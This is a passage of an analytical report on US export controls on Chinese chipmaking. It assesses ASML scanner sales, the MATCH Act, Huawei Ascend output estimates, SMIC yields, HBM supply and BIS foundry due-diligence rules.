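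The committee was more careful about diversion. It wrote that China "could be diverting" 1980i scanners to advanced production, and it did not investigate whether anyone had broken the law. Its figures are stronger evidence of a different workaround, in which unrestricted companies replaced restricted ones as buyers. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to Chinese companies that were already restricted fell by about $900 million. Its sales to companies on the restricted lists by February 2025 rose by $2 billion, and many of those companies had not yet been listed when they bought the tools.

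The committee also found that in 2024 the three American toolmakers together sold $786 million of equipment to companies that were restricted at the time, while Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion and ASML sold $2.98 billion. The October 2023 rule had brought the three countries' lists of controlled tools closer together, but Japan and the Netherlands had not agreed to match American restrictions on particular buyers. For a Chinese fab that needed lithography machines, this was probably a bigger gap than any transfer of tools between buildings.

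The controls did have some effect. The committee itself found that SMIC's advanced capacity had grown only a little since 2020, while China had expanded rapidly in mature chips.

### Should the ban cover the whole country?

If officials cannot tell where a scanner will end up, the simplest solution is to ban its sale to anyone in China. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would ban such sales for all immersion DUV machines. It would also ban foreign sales and technical support to every facility run by SMIC, CXMT, Huawei and two other companies, according to Senator Ricketts (2026), one of its sponsors. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before Washington imposed its own on their companies.

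By late November the bill was attached to the Senate's annual defence bill but was not yet law, so ASML's exports of these machines were still only partly restricted. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the Dutch government called the proposal unacceptable between partners. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk.

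ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the ban would speed up China's development of its own machines. The House committee replies that China set itself the goal of making immersion scanners in 2015, long before the controls, and may already be spending as much on the effort as its companies can absorb. The reply is convincing about China's motive but less so about demand from Chinese fabs, since a fab that can still buy a 1980i has little reason to put up with an unproven local machine.

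ASML now depends less on China. It expects the country to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). Demand for AI chips has greatly increased ASML's sales elsewhere, so the fall from 46% in late 2023 does not mean that the controls finally worked.

### Can China service the machines itself?

In October 2023 Patel and colleagues wrote that China should be able to service all of these tools domestically within two years. If so, cutting off foreign maintenance would soon have been useless for enforcing the rules.

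The forecast looks wrong. In October 2025, two years later, the House committee reported that ASML was still selling maintenance and repairs in China and was upgrading its repair centre in Beijing. No Chinese company had yet produced a commercially viable DUV machine. The pseudonymous lithography engineer @lithos_graphein (2026) estimates in *Lithography War* that China has about 350 advanced scanners in operation and that they still rely on ASML for parts and service. SemiAnalysis had changed its view by October 2024, when Patel and colleagues wrote that a full cut-off of sales and service could leave existing fabs "severely handicapped if not inoperable within six months".

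None of this is a direct test, because Chinese fabs have little need to replace ASML's engineers while they can still hire them. The MATCH Act would provide one by limiting the servicing of existing equipment. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls that limit the critical part of the bill, since it would affect machines that China already owns. @lithos_graphein thinks the limit would backfire badly, because a Chinese toolmaker could then take over the whole fleet, study the machines part by part and collect the operating data that ASML now keeps from its customers. On this view, China cannot service the scanners today partly because ASML still does it.

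## Could China make its own AI chips?

*Wafer Wars* also considered where China might get AI chips if it could not buy them from Nvidia. Patel and colleagues reported that Huawei had finished designing a successor to the Ascend 910, its 2019 AI chip, and that SMIC would make it on a 7-nanometre process. The new chip used high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit right beside the processor. China had bought millions of units of HBM that year from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung. No Chinese chip in mass production could use this memory, so Patel and colleagues concluded that it was for Huawei. They also thought CXMT would soon be able to make HBM.

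In November, Patel and colleagues placed the Ascend 910B, evidently the same chip, between Nvidia's A100 and H100 in performance. They said several large Chinese cloud companies were buying it.

The October report had predicted that Huawei's chip would beat anything Nvidia could legally sell in China, but this was only half true of the H20. The 910B was well ahead in arithmetic, since even an A100 has more than twice the H20's TPP. But the 910B has 64 gigabytes of memory, compared with 96 on the H20, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Huawei's later 910C combines two dies, but Epoch AI puts its memory bandwidth at about 3.2 terabytes per second, still below the H20's 4.0.

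### Could SMIC make millions of accelerators?

Patel and colleagues wrote that SMIC's 7-nanometre capacity was approaching 20,000 wafers a month, "enough for millions of accelerators at even 50% yields". Yield is the share of chips that work.

Epoch AI gives the area of each 910C die as about 665 square millimetres. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 80 of these, after allowing for the incomplete ones at the edge. The calculation is then:

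20,000 wafers × 12 months × 80 dies × 50% = 9.6 million working dies a year

That is enough for 9.6 million single-die chips like the 910B, or 4.8 million 910Cs. The claim's arithmetic is correct, because SMIC could have made two million 910Cs a year with less than half of its 7-nanometre lines.

A 50% yield was probably generous for such a large die, though. Defects are spread fairly evenly over a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one:

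Yield ≈ e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

In Epoch AI's example, 70% of phone processors measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect rate, about 18% of 665-square-millimetre dies would work, which reduces the annual total to 3.4 million dies, or 1.7 million 910Cs. The 70% is an assumption, and the true total may be higher because chipmakers can often make a flawed die usable by switching off the faulty part.

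SMIC also had other uses for the wafers. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, one wafer gives about 320 working phone processors but only 14 working Ascend dies. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a later SemiAnalysis report that Nishball did not co-write, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) explained that SMIC gave Ascend a fairly small share of its capacity because phone chips made better business sense. Huawei also has to compete for wafers with Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

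Packaging, the step that joins the dies to their memory, causes further losses, which Epoch AI estimates at about a fifth. It is also slow. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months from raw wafer to finished chip, compared with three for similar chips at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

The most serious omission was memory. A 910B needs four 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM and a 910C needs eight, so 9.6 million working dies would require about 38 million stacks a year. SemiAnalysis had counted only "millions" in China's stockpile. It treated the stockpile as evidence that Huawei's chip was coming and did not consider how many chips the stockpile could supply.

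### How many Ascends did Huawei make?

Estimates of Huawei's output differ by a factor of two or more. In 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated it at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Bloomberg's sources gave much lower numbers. They said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly twice its 2025 output, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*.

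| Year | Estimated Ascend output | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 507,000 | Patel and colleagues |
| 2025 | 805,000 | Patel and colleagues |
| 2025 | 800,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2025 | About 300,000 (910C only) | Bloomberg, via IEEE ComSoc |
| 2026 | 1.5 million | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | Up to 1.6 million dies, or about 800,000 two-die chips | Bloomberg, via IEEE ComSoc |

Different methods probably explain much of the gap between the estimates. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI largely use supplies of dies and memory to estimate how many chips Huawei could build, while Bloomberg's sources described the company's plans. Bloomberg also reported that Huawei had struggled for much of 2025 to get chips to customers. Epoch AI's model uses several of SemiAnalysis's figures, so their agreement for 2025 is weaker evidence than it looks. SemiAnalysis also rejected a widely reported estimate of 200,000 chips, mainly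 arguing that SMIC could make far more dies than that. That capacity would make a higher figure possible, but it doesn't show that Huawei reached it.

### The dies from TSMC

SMIC did not make all of these chips. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of US export controls. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers in 2024 through a front company, Sophgo.

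By SemiAnalysis's own figures, the Ascend chips that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 contained only 2.0 to 2.2 million dies. Dies made by TSMC could have accounted for all of them, even if a fifth of the packages had failed, so Huawei's output in those years is poor evidence of what SMIC could do. SemiAnalysis acknowledged that Huawei's output would have been much lower without TSMC, and a teardown that Epoch AI cites found TSMC dies and Korean memory in the 910C.

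SMIC did catch up. SemiAnalysis expected it to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, more than Huawei had memory for. That is roughly the scale *Wafer Wars* had described, about two years later. SemiAnalysis also wrote that 20,000 wafers a month could supply "millions of Ascend die per month", but this cannot be right, because 80 dies per wafer gives only 1.6 million even if every die works.

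### Checks on foundries' customers

A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, may not know how powerful a customer's chip will be. BIS noted that contracts can bar the foundry from examining the design file, and that another company may package the chip. In October 2023, BIS told foundries to treat a product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors as a warning sign, but it later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance thresholds.

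The Ascend die may have been one of them. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC also makes on a 7-nanometre process, has about 66 million transistors per square millimetre. At that density, a 665-square-millimetre die would have about 44 billion.

In BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued that January, the agency put the burden of proof on the manufacturer. Foundries and packaging companies must now presume that any logic chip made on a process of about 16 nanometres or below is a restricted data-centre AI chip and needs a licence. They can overcome the presumption in three ways:

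- A designer that BIS has approved, or one that qualifies as "authorized", attests that the chip is below the performance thresholds. To qualify, a designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries, have no Chinese parent and give the foundry information to pass on to BIS.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
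- A packaging company on BIS's approved list does the packaging and confirms the transistor count.

ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, a law firm's summary, adds that some chips without HBM are allowed more transistors. The count covers the whole package, so a designer cannot pass the test by splitting a large processor into several small dies. An Ascend die with about 44 billion transistors would fail the test by itself.

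The second and third routes were still open to Chinese designers and their foreign subsidiaries. In November 2026, BIS narrowed both with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that also restricts renting computing power to Chinese companies. According to the South Korean technology newspaper article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), neither route is now available if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. These designers must use the first route. The aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up a front company in Southeast Asia, splitting an AI processor into dies below the transistor limit and ordering them from a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea.

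A front company in any other country can still use the second and third routes if it hides its Chinese owners. In September 2025, eight months after the first rule, SemiAnalysis believed that Huawei was still getting networking chips and server processors from TSMC through such companies.

### Memory became the limit

BIS announced restrictions on HBM sales to China on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December, and Samsung shipped seven million stacks in between. Patel and colleagues estimated that China had bought a total of 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. The total is enough for about 1.6 million Huawei 910Cs, which use eight stacks each. *Wafer Wars* correctly linked the Korean memory to Huawei, but much of the stockpile arrived more than a year after the paper was published.

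The rule also left out HBM already attached to a processor. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) describes how several Taiwanese companies reportedly used this gap by loosely attaching Samsung memory to very simple chips so that buyers in China could remove it. SemiAnalysis thinks this trade has stopped.

By September 2025, Patel and colleagues had concluded that HBM was the bottleneck for Chinese AI chips. They pointed out that Beijing had asked Washington to relax the HBM controls in trade talks, but had not asked for lithography tools or more access to TSMC. They expected CXMT to make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, so Huawei's production would fall sharply once the foreign memory ran out. They thought Huawei could make more than five million if it had unlimited HBM.

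AI Frontiers was more optimistic about Chinese memory in February 2026. It estimated that Chinese companies would make about seven million HBM stacks that year (it calls them dies, but its calculation treats them as stacks). At eight stacks per chip, with 70% of the finished chips working, that would be enough for about 600,000 accelerators. Epoch AI's estimate, enough Chinese HBM for about 240,000 Huawei chips, is closer to SemiAnalysis's. The estimates differ partly because AI Frontiers covers all Chinese chip designers, while Epoch AI counts only Huawei's share and allows five months for a wafer to become a finished chip.

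The lower estimates look more likely. Downing (2026) reported on 25 November, in *China's memory giants have a record year*, that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own HBM from a source it had not named. CXMT was much further from large-scale production in October 2023 than *Wafer Wars* implied.

### How Huawei raised its output in 2026

Huawei's output probably did not fall in 2026, because the company designed a chip that needs no HBM. Epoch AI estimates that half of the year's 1.5 million Ascend chips are 950PRs, which probably use LPDDR, a slower and cheaper kind of memory that CXMT already makes in volume. Another 430,000 are 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM. The other 320,000 are 950DTs, a version of the new chip with faster memory, and about 80,000 of those use smuggled HBM.

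The 950PR has only half the 910C's memory bandwidth, so Huawei sells it for processing prompts, where arithmetic speed matters more. SemiAnalysis had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for large-scale inference, but it had not accounted for a chip that only processes prompts.

Wafer supply probably did not limit production of Huawei's 950 chips. Huawei reduced the size of each die from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, which improves the yield. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, SMIC would need about 3,500 wafers a month to make all the 950s, or 6% of the 60,000 a month that SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's advanced lines to reach in 2026. The 950 uses a newer process that may have more defects, but that capacity would cover even several times as many wafers.

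The number of chips also overstates Huawei's strength. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million Ascends have the arithmetic performance of 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's output for the year equals 23 million H100s. Huawei still cannot meet demand in China. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that at its September 2026 conference the company brought forward the training version of its next chip by three quarters, but admitted that supply could not keep up.

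### Did China take a separate path in AI?

*Wafer Wars* also suggested that the controls might push China towards different hardware and AI techniques. It predicted heavy Chinese investment in in-memory computing, where the memory itself does the calculations; neuromorphic chips, which imitate networks of neurons; or some other analogue approach. It said that none of these yet showed promise for transformers, but that new kinds of model might suit them better.

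Chinese laboratories mostly kept building transformers and looking for Nvidia chips to train them on. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all trained mainly on Nvidia chips, and that ByteDance had trained its Seed models on an American cloud. Chinese companies have used more domestic chips since then, but Epoch AI finds that they still choose Nvidia when they can get it.

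Huawei has moved closer to Nvidia's approach. It gave up some of the Ascend 950's die area to support the programming model behind CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. The main difference is scale. To make up for weaker chips, Huawei plans to connect as many as 8,192 of them in one system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. It also hopes to stack memory directly on logic one day, which would shorten the distance data travels, but the logic would still do the calculations.

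Chinese research groups work on neuromorphic chips, so the prediction about investment may be partly right. But no leading Chinese laboratory is known to have trained its main models on them. The prediction depended on China losing access to hardware that runs transformers well, which never happened. Chinese companies could buy the H20 for more than a year, rent better Nvidia chips abroad and use Huawei's for much of their inference, so they had little reason to switch to an unproven technology.
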